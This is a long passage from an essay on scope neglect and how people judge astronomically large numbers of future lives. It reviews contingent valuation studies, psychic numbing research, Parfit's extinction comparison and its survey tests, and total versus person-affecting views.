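The numbers in these studies stop near a trillion. The largest amount in the relief package experiment was $2 trillion, and the students' longest distance was 4.8 billion miles. The number 10^24 is a trillion times as large as a trillion.

Psychologists have occasionally tested slightly larger numbers. In one study, 60 people placed numbers on lines ending at 10, 1,000 and 10^16. They spaced the numbers almost evenly on the line ending at 10 and compressed them most on the line ending at 10^16. The instructions told them to put the numbers wherever they thought looked good, so the study measured inclination more than ability. The largest of these endpoints, 10^16, is a hundred-millionth of 10^24.

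Extending the findings to the stakes of extinction is therefore a guess. It seems reasonable to expect that people who confuse millions with billions will do no better with 10^21 and 10^24, for which they have neither everyday words nor experience. But some of the errors came from number words, and those might be less of a problem for someone who works entirely in exponents. No experiment described here shows which effect is stronger.

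### Aids for numbers of this size

Powers of ten preserve the whole quantity and make multiplication easy, but they make it hard to see how far apart two numbers are. According to Nautilus, Landy has found that writing out the zeros works no better than the words "million" and "billion", and his unpublished work suggests that exponents can confuse people even more. Writing out the ratio in words is a safer way to compare two powers of ten.

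That ratio is often more informative than either number. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24 lives, and their cautious estimate is 10^14, which is ten billion times smaller. If a metre-long line represented the main estimate, the cautious one would take up about the width of an atom. But a ratio leaves out the absolute amounts. Ten billion lives and one life have the same ratio, and a decision might well depend on which pair of numbers is at stake.

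Rescaling divides every number by the same amount, which makes the numbers smaller but preserves their ratios. About 10^11 people have lived, so the cautious estimate comes to a thousand future lives for each past one, which most people can make some sense of. The main estimate comes to ten trillion future lives for each past one, and no one has shown that rescaling helps with numbers that large.

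A second step reaches larger numbers by taking the entire Earth-only future of 10^14 lives as the unit. On that scale, 10^24 lives are ten billion such futures, or slightly more than one for every person now alive. This is Kant's method again, and it has the weakness he identified, that someone who reaches the last step may no longer have a clear idea of the first.

Presenting a quantity as a total or as an average per person can also change people's judgments. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* describes the same facts in both ways. The wealthiest 10% of Americans together hold about three times as much wealth as everyone else together, but the average person in that top 10% holds 27 times as much as the average person in the rest of the country. The second figure is nine times the first because the rest of the country has nine times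 as many people. Participants who saw average wealth supported redistribution significantly more than those who saw totals. Someone who wanted to make the future look overwhelming, or negligible, could choose a unit that has that effect.

Comparing large numbers with familiar quantities works well at first. Nautilus gives the popular example that a million seconds is nearly 12 days, while a billion seconds is almost 32 years. The article also reports that putting unfamiliar numbers in perspective, such as by saying that Americans own about one firearm per person, helped people recall those numbers, estimate others and notice errors. But for much larger numbers, the comparisons are also too large to imagine: 10^14 seconds is about three million years, and 10^24 seconds is over two million times the age of the universe.

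A comment on the forum post *Antidotes to Number Numbness* raises a further problem with physical size. A cruise ship is 60 times as long as a minivan and 100,000 times as heavy, so it isn't clear which ratio someone picturing the two should take away. The commenter prefers units of time, which have only one dimension.

Familiarity with a unit can also come from working with it. Nautilus quotes the astronomer Priyamvada Natarajan, who says she probably has a better sense of the mass of the Sun than of an ounce. She compares large masses with one another instead of converting them into everyday units. But astronomers can check their estimates against observations, while someone who works with estimates of future lives might grow comfortable with them without getting better at judging them.

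All these aids apply to quantities that already have a number, which creates a bias toward those quantities. Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, argue that people find numerical differences easier to compare than other differences, and so become more sensitive to them when making trade-offs. People may give less weight to whether future lives would be happy or free than to how many there would be, simply because happiness and freedom usually aren't expressed as numbers.

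### Changing the exponent by three

Descartes noticed that his image of a chiliagon (1,000 sides) was the same as his image of a myriagon (10,000 sides). We can similarly test whether a judgment about the future depends on the number it cites by changing that number by a factor of 1,000 and seeing whether the judgment changes. Participants who supported a $718 billion proposal about as much as a $718 million one failed a version of this test. Anyone who read Newberry's sceptical estimate without noticing that it was 100,000 times too high for its inputs also failed it, in effect.

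Greaves and MacAskill imagine a project that, with 10^14 future lives at stake, saves more expected lives per dollar than bednets if it costs less than $4 billion. With 10^11 lives at stake, it would have to cost less than $4 million. If the project costs $1 billion, someone who compares the two by cost per expected life should therefore approve of it in the first case and reject it in the second. Someone who approves of it in both is relying on something other than this calculation.

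The test is less informative when the question is yes-or-no and the numbers are far from the threshold. At 10^24 lives, matching the same project with bednets would cost several hundred thousand times the world's annual economic output. Reducing the number of lives to 10^21 doesn't change whether the project is worth $1 billion. In such cases it is better to ask for the maximum worth spending, which should fall by a factor of a thousand.

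A judgment can also stay the same for good reasons. The number of lives cancels out of Bostrom's comparison between safety and speed, so changing it should not affect the answer. Someone who thinks that future lives have no moral weight, or who deliberately limits how much very large numbers can count, will also give the same answer. But they can give that reason before they see the second number. Leaving a few days between the two versions also helps, because anyone who sees 10^24 and 10^27 side by side knows which answer is supposed to be larger.

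## Checking feelings against the number of lives

A person can calculate correctly with 10^24 lives and still feel no more about them than about a million. Much of the evidence on whether feelings scale with numbers comes from environmental economics. Economists wanted to value things that nobody sells, such as clean lakes and living seabirds, so they described a protection programme to people and asked how much they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. People show scope neglect when they offer about the same amount however many lives the programme would save.

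Payments are only a rough guide to feelings, because they also depend on people's incomes and on whether they believe the programme would work.

### Birds in oil ponds

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known experiment. Exxon hired the research group after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, because it expected officials to use contingent valuation to estimate the damage. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon did not influence their choice of topics or methods.

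Visitors to two shopping malls read about waste-oil ponds in which migrating waterfowl die, and wrote down the most they would pay to have covers put over the ponds. Some read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 or 200,000. On average, the three groups offered $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in every group. If people had valued each bird equally, the group that read about 200,000 birds would have offered about $8,000.

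Individual answers ranged from $0 to $1,550, so the averages are imprecise. With just under 300 people in each group, the true average for the largest programme could plausibly be anywhere from $21 below to $37 above that for the smallest. The experiment can't show that people ignored the number completely, but it rules out anything close to a proportional response. Desvousges and colleagues discarded 29% of the questionnaires, mostly because people gave no figure or refused to pay as a protest.

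In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997), the economist Richard Carson criticises the experiment because the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to offer very different amounts, since all three were small. Carson also thinks that a quick survey in a shopping mall encourages careless answers, but he accepts that the experiment is probably evidence of scope neglect.

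Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122, which don't rise steadily with the number of birds. But when Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88. The medians, which extreme answers hardly affect, were $25, $30 and $50. People in this version offered more for more birds, but the median only doubled when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

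### A factor of 600 that should be 60

A survey about drinking water is often cited as evidence that people neglect scope even when human lives are at stake. Yudkowsky reports that when the risk rose 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 annual deaths per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23.

These risks can't be right. The survey took place in 1985 in Herrin, an Illinois town of about 10,000 people, and concerned chemicals that form when chlorine disinfects water. At 2.43 deaths per 1,000, these chemicals would kill 24 people a year in Herrin alone, but *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) cites estimates of between 2 and 100 deaths a year in the entire United States. The original report, *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method* (Mitchell and Carson, 1986), gives the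 risks in deaths per 100,000, and the smallest is 0.04. An increase from 0.04 to 2.43 is a factor of about 60.

The confusion is probably an honest mistake, since Carson and Mitchell's later paper itself has "per thousand" four times where it should have "per 100,000". The fourfold increase in payment looks about right, because an equation that Carson and Mitchell fitted to the average answers gives a factor of 4.4 for the same two risks.

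Yudkowsky's source for the figures is *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (Carson and Mitchell, 1995), which reports a test that rejects the hypothesis that people are insensitive to scope. Both descriptions of the result are fair, because people in Herrin offered clearly more to avoid larger risks, but their offers rose much more slowly than the risks did.

Getting even this much sensitivity took a lot of preparation. Carson and Mitchell spent six months on focus groups and practice interviews and found that many people could not follow a chart with a logarithmic scale. They replaced it with a ladder of familiar risks and magnified its lowest rungs in two steps. They also translated each risk into cigarettes, so that one airline flight equalled two cigarettes in a lifetime and a career as a stuntman equalled 33,000. Each interview then took about half an hour.

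The answers imply very different prices for a life, depending on the size of the risk reduction. According to the fitted equation, an average household would pay about $13 a year to lower everyone's risk by one death per 100,000 people. With 2.86 people per household, that is about $4.50 per person, or $450,000 from 100,000 people to prevent one expected death. The same calculation gives about $3.5 million per life for the smallest reduction in the survey and $110,000 for the largest.

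### What it takes to pass a scope test

Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people offered to pay significantly different amounts for programmes of different sizes. He concludes that scope neglect is not inevitable and mostly appears in surveys with small samples, poor descriptions or hurried interviews. In two cases, researchers found no sensitivity to size at first, but found it after explaining the programmes more clearly.

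Carson also reexamines results that critics had used as evidence against contingent valuation. Daniel Kahneman claimed that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson reads the difference from Kahneman's graph as about 50%, and points out that Kahneman never published a statistical test of it. In a survey by Diamond and colleagues, people offered an average of $28.54 to protect one wilderness area and $78.90 to protect 57, although the single area contained about a tenth of the total land.

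A scope test normally checks only whether people pay more for a larger benefit, not whether they pay enough more. The table shows how much payments rose in four of these surveys, both overall and for each tenfold increase in the size of the benefit.

| Survey | Increase in what was at stake | Increase in payment | Increase per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls (average) | 100 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
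| Birds, thinking aloud (median) | 100 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Drinking water (average) | 60 times | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Wilderness areas (average) | 10 times | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |

All but the first of these count as successes for contingent valuation, yet none comes near a tenfold increase.

This can be rational. A household that offers $80 to save 2,000 birds may be unable to spend $8,000 on 200,000, and someone who has already paid to protect one lake may care less about the next. As Carson says, economic theory implies that payments should rise, but we can't derive by how much without further assumptions. His defence works for people spending their own money, but is less helpful for judging lives, because the hundredth person to be rescued has as much to lose as the first. To separate how people value lives from how much they will spend, researchers have to ask about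 lives without making people pay for them.

### Numbing to lives at risk

In one experiment in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997), people rated aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees, either in a camp of 11,000 or in one of 250,000. They judged the programme more beneficial in the smaller camp, even though it would save the same number of lives in both.

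In another study, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. The typical answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The money was the same in both cases and did not come from the participants, so a limited budget cannot explain why they required eleven times as many lives.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. Adding one candle to a dark room makes an obvious difference, but adding it to a room with a hundred candles does not. In *Valuing life* (2024), Paul Slovic describes the resulting incoherence, in which people highly value and protect a life when it is the only one at risk but value it less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

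Because of this pattern, saving a million people looks trivial next to 10^24 possible future lives, although each person saved would gain just as much however many others existed.

### Why feelings level off

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and they make different predictions about very large numbers.

One explanation is that people respond to a typical image. Kahneman and colleagues, whom Yudkowsky quotes, suggest that readers of the bird question picture an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. Their feelings about this bird largely determine how much they offer to pay, and the bird looks the same whether it stands for 2,000 others or 200,000. In some studies, the number may add a little to the feeling, but it does not multiply it. If this is right, people will feel about equally strongly about 10^14 and 10^24 future lives if they imagine the same person for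 both, and may feel very little if they can't imagine anyone in particular.

Kahneman and Jack Knetsch instead proposed that people are buying moral satisfaction. They give enough to feel good about having helped, and that amount depends on the giver rather than on the birds. A simple version of the theory predicts similar payments for all good causes. Carson replies that payments vary widely. In different studies, people offered $275 on average for a very large improvement in the country's water quality, but less than $1 to prevent ten days of poor visibility in the Grand Canyon. He adds that economists care about what people will pay, not why. The motive matters more for someone deciding how much to do about existential risk. If a small donation is enough to satisfy them, a larger estimate of what is at stake gives them no further reason to act.

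A third proposal, from a British Academy article, is that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill very few people, so people learn to notice the difference between 2 deaths and 20 but not between 20,000 and 200,000. If so, people in countries that rarely experience mass deaths should find a medium-sized disaster more shocking than people elsewhere do. Comparison with known events also wouldn't help people distinguish the deaths of 8 billion people from the loss of 10^24 future lives, because both exceed every toll anyone has encountered.

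Finally, feelings may rise with the logarithm of the number of lives, which is how Yudkowsky interprets Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' results. Multiplying the number by ten would then always add the same amount of feeling.

### The logarithmic case

Suppose the strength of a feeling is proportional to the logarithm of the number of lives lost. The base-10 logarithm of 8 billion, roughly the number of people now alive, is 9.9, and the logarithm of 10^24 is 24. The feeling about losing 10^24 lives would therefore be about 2.4 times as strong as the feeling about losing 8 billion. Since the number of lives is 125 trillion times as large, the feeling per life would fall by a factor of about 50 trillion.

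This formula gives a feeling of zero for one death, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Adding 1 to the number of deaths before taking the logarithm fixes this and barely changes the result for large numbers. The loss of everyone alive would then feel 33 times as bad as a single death, and the loss of 10^24 lives 80 times as bad. Both figures are well below Yudkowsky's limit of a thousand times the grief of one funeral.

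The effect of a rescue on the feeling shrinks even faster as the number of people at risk grows. If two people are about to die and someone saves one of them, the feeling falls by more than a third. If 10^24 people would otherwise die and someone saves half of them, the logarithm falls from 24 to 23.7, and the feeling falls by just over 1%.

The formula fits some of the evidence better than the rest. It predicts that the average offer in the bird survey would rise from $80 for 2,000 birds to about $129 for 200,000, but people in the malls offered an average of only $88. The typical offer from people who thought aloud was closer to the prediction, rising slightly more than predicted.

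The drinking-water answers follow a different curve. In Carson and Mitchell's fitted equation, each tenfold increase in risk multiplies the payment by 2.3 instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If feelings about lives followed the same rule, going from 8 billion to 10^24 would make them about 130,000 times as strong rather than 2.4 times. Neither figure is reliable, because no experiment has tested feelings about numbers anywhere near 10^24, and the water survey measured payments for small risks. The two curves are also hard to tell apart over the range researchers have studied, so the figure of 2.4 is only an illustration of how numb people might be.

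Feelings may even weaken as numbers grow. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes some studies in which people's willingness to help levels off quickly as the number of victims rises, and others in which it declines. A logarithm never declines, so it cannot explain the second group of results.

### One victim or many

In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (2006), Slovic introduces this decline with a remark by Mother Teresa: "If I look at the mass I will never act." He writes that most people will make a great effort to rescue one person whose plight they learn about, but often become indifferent when that person is one of many.

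A widely cited experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) seemed to confirm this. People who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference. They asked about hypothetical donations instead of real ones, which might have affected the result. But they also reanalysed the earlier literature and found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. The special appeal of a single victim is therefore much less certain than its fame suggests. The failed replication doesn't show that people respond well to numbers, though, because a group that gives no more to help millions than to help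 one girl is still neglecting scope.

### Two options side by side

In most of the experiments about birds, each person saw only one number. Psychologists call this separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people judge two or more options together, which makes numbers much easier to use.

Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Slovic and colleagues in which people rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 among those who read that it would save 150 lives, and 13.6 among those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives. Even saving 85% of 150 lives got more support than saving all 150. Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether 150 lives is a lot, but 98% is clearly close to the maximum. Anyone who saw both descriptions could work out that 98% of 150 is less than 150.

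Carson reports that people who value several levels of the same thing almost always respond to the differences. Critics reply that respondents are only trying to look consistent and would give a higher figure for anything bigger. He answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California, which asked people to value three successive rises in the water level. They put a high value on the first rise, a higher one on the second, and a much lower one on the third. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers, so they had evidently thought about what the water would do.

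The Herrin survey shows a drawback of joint evaluation. Each person valued three reductions in risk, from either a low set or a high set. The largest reduction in the low set was 1.33 deaths per 100,000, and 42% of people would pay nothing for it. The smallest in the high set was 2.43, and 58% would pay nothing for it, although it was almost twice as large. People were partly responding to whether a reduction was the largest or smallest on offer. So although someone who compares 10^14 lives with 10^24 should get the order right, how much more they care about the second may depend on what else is in the comparison. For example, 10^24 might look small if 10^45 were also on the list.

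### Whether feelings need to keep up

Adam Smith thought people could act well without feeling in proportion to the numbers. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, he imagines an earthquake swallowing China and everyone in it. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of human life, and return to his business or pleasure as though nothing had happened. He would lie awake tonight if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would "snore with the most profound security" over the ruin of a hundred million strangers.

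Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answers that the thought fills us with horror. Smith thinks the man's benevolence is too feeble to explain his refusal. He attributes it to reason, principle and conscience, through which the man recognises that he is only one person among many and no better than any other. Smith also credits a love of what is honourable and noble, so he thinks the man acts partly from feeling.

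The man neglects scope in his feelings but not in his choice. The question helps him by making him compare his finger directly with the hundred million people. He also doesn't need to count them. Presumably he would refuse to kill even one stranger to save his finger, so the same principle would give the same answer if China had a thousand inhabitants. Such a principle could rule out gambling with humanity's survival for a trivial gain. It would not be enough to decide whether to spend a million dollars or a billion on making extinction slightly less likely, because that depends on the number of lives at stake.

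David Hume gives a reason to doubt that principle can motivate people without feeling. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reason only discovers facts and connections between them, and that a person acts on a discovery only if it bears on something they already want or fear. He therefore writes that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". If he is right, no calculation about 10^24 lives can by itself move anyone who does not care about future people.

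But Hume thinks a motive can guide a person's conduct while producing very little emotion. He distinguishes violent passions, such as rage, from calm ones, such as a settled kindness towards children. He also observes that we correct for distance when we judge people's characters, even when our feelings don't change. A pharmacist who orders vaccines for 300,000 children instead of 3,000 can get the order right without caring a hundred times as much, as long as she wants children to be healthy and multiplies the doses by 100. Hume's theory therefore requires some concern for future people, but that concern can stay the same size while we use arithmetic to account for their number.

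The German philosopher Günther Anders was less confident. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956), he describes a gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine or feel. They can build a bomb that kills hundreds of thousands, but cannot picture that many deaths, let alone mourn or regret them. Anders thought this made large crimes easier to commit than small ones, because the horror that holds someone back from killing one person fails when there are too many victims to imagine.

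This is a serious objection to relying on Smith's example, because his man knows that he must choose between his finger and a hundred million lives. Someone who does a small part of the work on a dangerous technology may never face such a choice, so nothing prompts their conscience. Anders recommended exercises to stretch the imagination to match what we can do. These may help people notice that a decision is important, but given the evidence about numbing, they are unlikely to produce feelings that distinguish a billion lives from a trillion.

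Slovic's position has elements of both views. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts et al., 2013) makes the strong claim that, without feeling, information "lacks meaning" and people will not use it in their decisions. Its example is the genocide in Darfur, which people knew was happening but did not feel was real. The paper considers ways to make such events more vivid, but concludes that people cannot depend on intuitive feelings alone, and that societies also need laws and institutions that commit them in advance to what careful reasoning about their obligations requires.

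Unlike feelings, a rule adopted in advance can scale with the number of lives at stake. A government that uses one price per life for all its safety programmes will treat saving 200,000 people as a hundred times as valuable as saving 2,000, whatever its officials feel. But somebody has to choose the price, and people's reactions to particular cases are a poor guide. Answers from residents of one Illinois town implied prices ranging from $110,000 to $3.5 million per life, depending on the size of the risk the interviewer asked about.

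## Judging whether the lost future counts, and how much

If humanity dies out, the people alive at the time lose the rest of their lives, and an unknown number of later people never live at all. Almost everyone counts the first loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit offers a comparison that shows how much weight someone gives the second. He considers three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Peace is the best outcome and the death of everyone is the worst. Parfit asks which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war that kills 99%, or the one between that war and the war that kills everyone.

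In a world of 8 billion people, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills the remaining 80 million. Someone who counts only deaths will think the first step is about a hundred times worse. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and the second step also removes everyone who would have descended from them. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 10^14 future lives, it removes more than 12,000 times as many lives as the first step. Parfit thought the second step was worse, though he expected most people to say the first was.

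### Testing Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, presented the comparison to 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. These add up to 2,302, although the abstract gives 2,507. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not say what the catastrophe was. They also lowered the first death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

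Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues count people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

Each person saw one of five versions. The second replaced humans with zebras. In the third, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but killed nobody. The fourth was the original with a reminder about the long-term consequences, which explained that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that left survivors. In the last, people read that, unless everyone died, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, "better than today in every conceivable way". The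 students saw only the first and last versions.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them to think about the future.

The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including a third of the students who saw the original version. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world. If we count everyone left out as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figure falls from 23% to 19% for the original version and from 50% to 39% for the version with the reminder, so the reminder still doubles the share.

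Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterility versions because they suspected that sympathy for the victims keeps people's attention on the deaths. The results mostly fit that idea, though the American result for sterility narrowly missed statistical significance. The zebra result also has another explanation. Many people care about the survival of an animal species without caring much about individual animals, so their answers may reveal little about how they value the future of humanity.

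### Forgetting the future or doubting it

Comparing the versions gives a rough idea of how many people forget about the future and how many have thought about it but don't give it much weight. About 23% of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. The reminder raised the share by 27 percentage points, and the promise of a wonderful future raised it by 26 more. The remaining 23% did not find extinction uniquely bad even then. Since different people saw each version, this division into quarters is only an estimate. The corresponding American figures are 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%.

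Only the second quarter looks like a failure to consider the future, and even that is uncertain. People learned from the reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members, which they may not have assumed before. Someone who thought civilisation would never recover had a good reason to see the two catastrophes as similar.

The third quarter may have considered the future and doubted that it would be good. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and that those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a fairly strong correlation of 0.51). People who share Parfit's values can still give different answers because they disagree about how good the future will be, which is a question of fact.

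The remaining people didn't change their answer when promised a long and happy future. They may not have read carefully, but their answer also follows from the moral view that the happiness people would have is not a reason to create them. The same survey asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the "better" side of the midpoint. People who gave higher answers were more likely to call extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22.

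Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more carefully. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were indeed more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The effect looks small. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.6 for the British sample and 1.2 for the American one, but the 1.6 is probably a misprint for 1.16. The regression coefficient printed beside it is 0.15, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.16. That would raise a 23% chance of agreeing with Parfit to only about 26%.

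People who had made existential risk their main cause gave very different answers. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 of them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, as did 35 of 37 in the version where the future was very good. These results show that the question detects a view people act on, but not that reflection leads to that view, because these people had probably met Parfit's argument already, and anyone it failed to convince would be less likely to join such a group.

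### A different mode of thinking

Yudkowsky offers another explanation for why people respond oddly to extinction. The largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people. He writes that much larger death tolls, and especially the extinction of the whole species, seem to trigger "a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They stop seeing deaths as bad and treat a happy ending as a matter of taste, as they would in a novel. His evidence was also anecdotal, and he asked for experiments.

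Later surveys found that a minority of people talk this way. Schubert and colleagues report that 78% of their American sample called extinction bad, and that people on average felt a moral obligation to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said good.

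None of this tests whether people switch to a different mode of thinking. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same kind of question about disasters of increasing size and look for a point where the answers change in kind. Parfit's comparison doesn't test it either, because a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity is already about a hundred times deadlier than the Second World War. If Yudkowsky is right, both catastrophes in the experiment could have triggered the same detachment.

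Coleman and colleagues found that people's answers depend on whether they consider extinction by itself or alongside other issues. When asked about it alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, and the median respondent wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it. In a different American sample that ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The median estimate in both samples was a 5% chance of extinction within a century, so people were not assuming it was a remote possibility. The median respondent in the first sample said extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve top priority.

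Two experiments then tried to change these priorities. In the first, half of 1,000 participants began by saying how likely the destruction of a city of one million people would have to be to deserve top priority. They then gave a median threshold of 9.5% for human extinction, compared with 20% in the other group, but were no more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare or education. In the second, people received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions, and were then told to apply it. Their priorities were also no different from those of an untrained group.

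Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, though they also allow that people may care more about relieving present suffering. People may also have counted only those now alive, since the training left open which lives count as part of the harm. It taught them to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, using examples such as a volcano that might kill thousands. Someone who counts only people now alive could multiply a 5% chance of extinction by 8 billion deaths and get 400 million expected deaths over the century, or 4 million a year. Bostrom's 2026 paper puts deaths from all present causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Many of those deaths come late in life, and nobody can prevent all of them, but a person could do this calculation correctly and still rank healthcare above extinction. Whether that ranking is a mistake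 depends on which moral view is right.

### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes an early statement of this view by Henry Sidgwick, who held that a population should grow to the point where total happiness, not average happiness, is greatest. Creating a happy person therefore adds as much to the total as giving the same amount of happiness to people who already exist.

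The verdict on Parfit's comparison then follows from the size of the future, so long as future lives are good on balance. If they contained more misery than happiness, the same view would count extinction as an improvement. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that future lives would be worth living, since people commonly think this of most lives today, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least minimally decent conditions. That ability is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that such a civilisation would provide those conditions for its members.

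A person can reach this verdict without being a utilitarian. Bostrom points out that well-being could include friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as one person's good doesn't count for less because many others are also doing well or because it comes later.

Ordinary people's reasons for thinking extinction is bad only partly overlap with this. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rate such reasons, the most popular were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Losing all human progress could be a very great loss, but it may be no greater if 10^24 people would have inherited that progress than if 10^14 would have.

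### Counting only people who will exist anyway

According to person-affecting views, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If a life never begins, nobody is harmed, because there is no one for whom living would have been better. In Parfit's comparison, the second step, from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone, then adds 80 million deaths, plus any harm to people whose work and hopes depended on someone coming after them. On these views, that is plainly a smaller loss than the first step, from peace to the war that kills 99%.

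Bostrom applied the person-affecting view to extinction in the same 2003 paper that calculated the losses from delay. Sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. He describes this as a large disaster, but in "the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. He concludes that someone with this view should treat extinction risk as very important without letting it dominate everything else, and should work on it if that is where they can do the most good. If future lives also count, 10^14 lives of a hundred years each would contain 10^16 years, about 40,000 times the 240 billion lost by people already alive. With the main figure of 10^24 lives, the ratio is about 400 trillion.

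But Bostrom sees an exception if medicine learns to halt ageing within the lifetimes of people alive today, who might then survive to benefit from space settlement. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, because technological forecasts have such a poor record. If those who survived lived a billion years, a 1% chance would give each person 10 million expected years of life, 250,000 times the 40 they would otherwise have, and extinction would again be an astronomical loss.

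On a person-affecting view, how much the lost future counts depends on whether a billion years of life would be anything like a billion times as good as one year. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, so extra resources may soon stop helping. He thinks extra years and greater mental powers might be different. Even if they are, the person-affecting view differs in practice from the total view, because present people benefit only if life-extending medicine arrives before they die, which gives them a reason to want speed as well as safety.

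Bostrom's 2026 paper on AI examines this trade-off, and its 97% threshold for an immediate launch depends on the size of the reward. By the same formula, if success raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. Giving less weight to later years usually makes waiting more attractive, while giving extra weight to the worst off makes it less attractive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom appears to have replied to criticism online, writing that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or endorse it all things considered, and that he sees it as one possible part of a more complicated view.

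One difficulty for person-affecting views is that our actions affect who is born as well as how many. A large change in energy policy will alter where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone will exist who would have existed without the policy. If the only people who matter are those who will exist whatever we do, then almost nobody alive in 2300 matters, and a policy that leaves them a ruined climate wrongs almost none of them, which few people are willing to accept.

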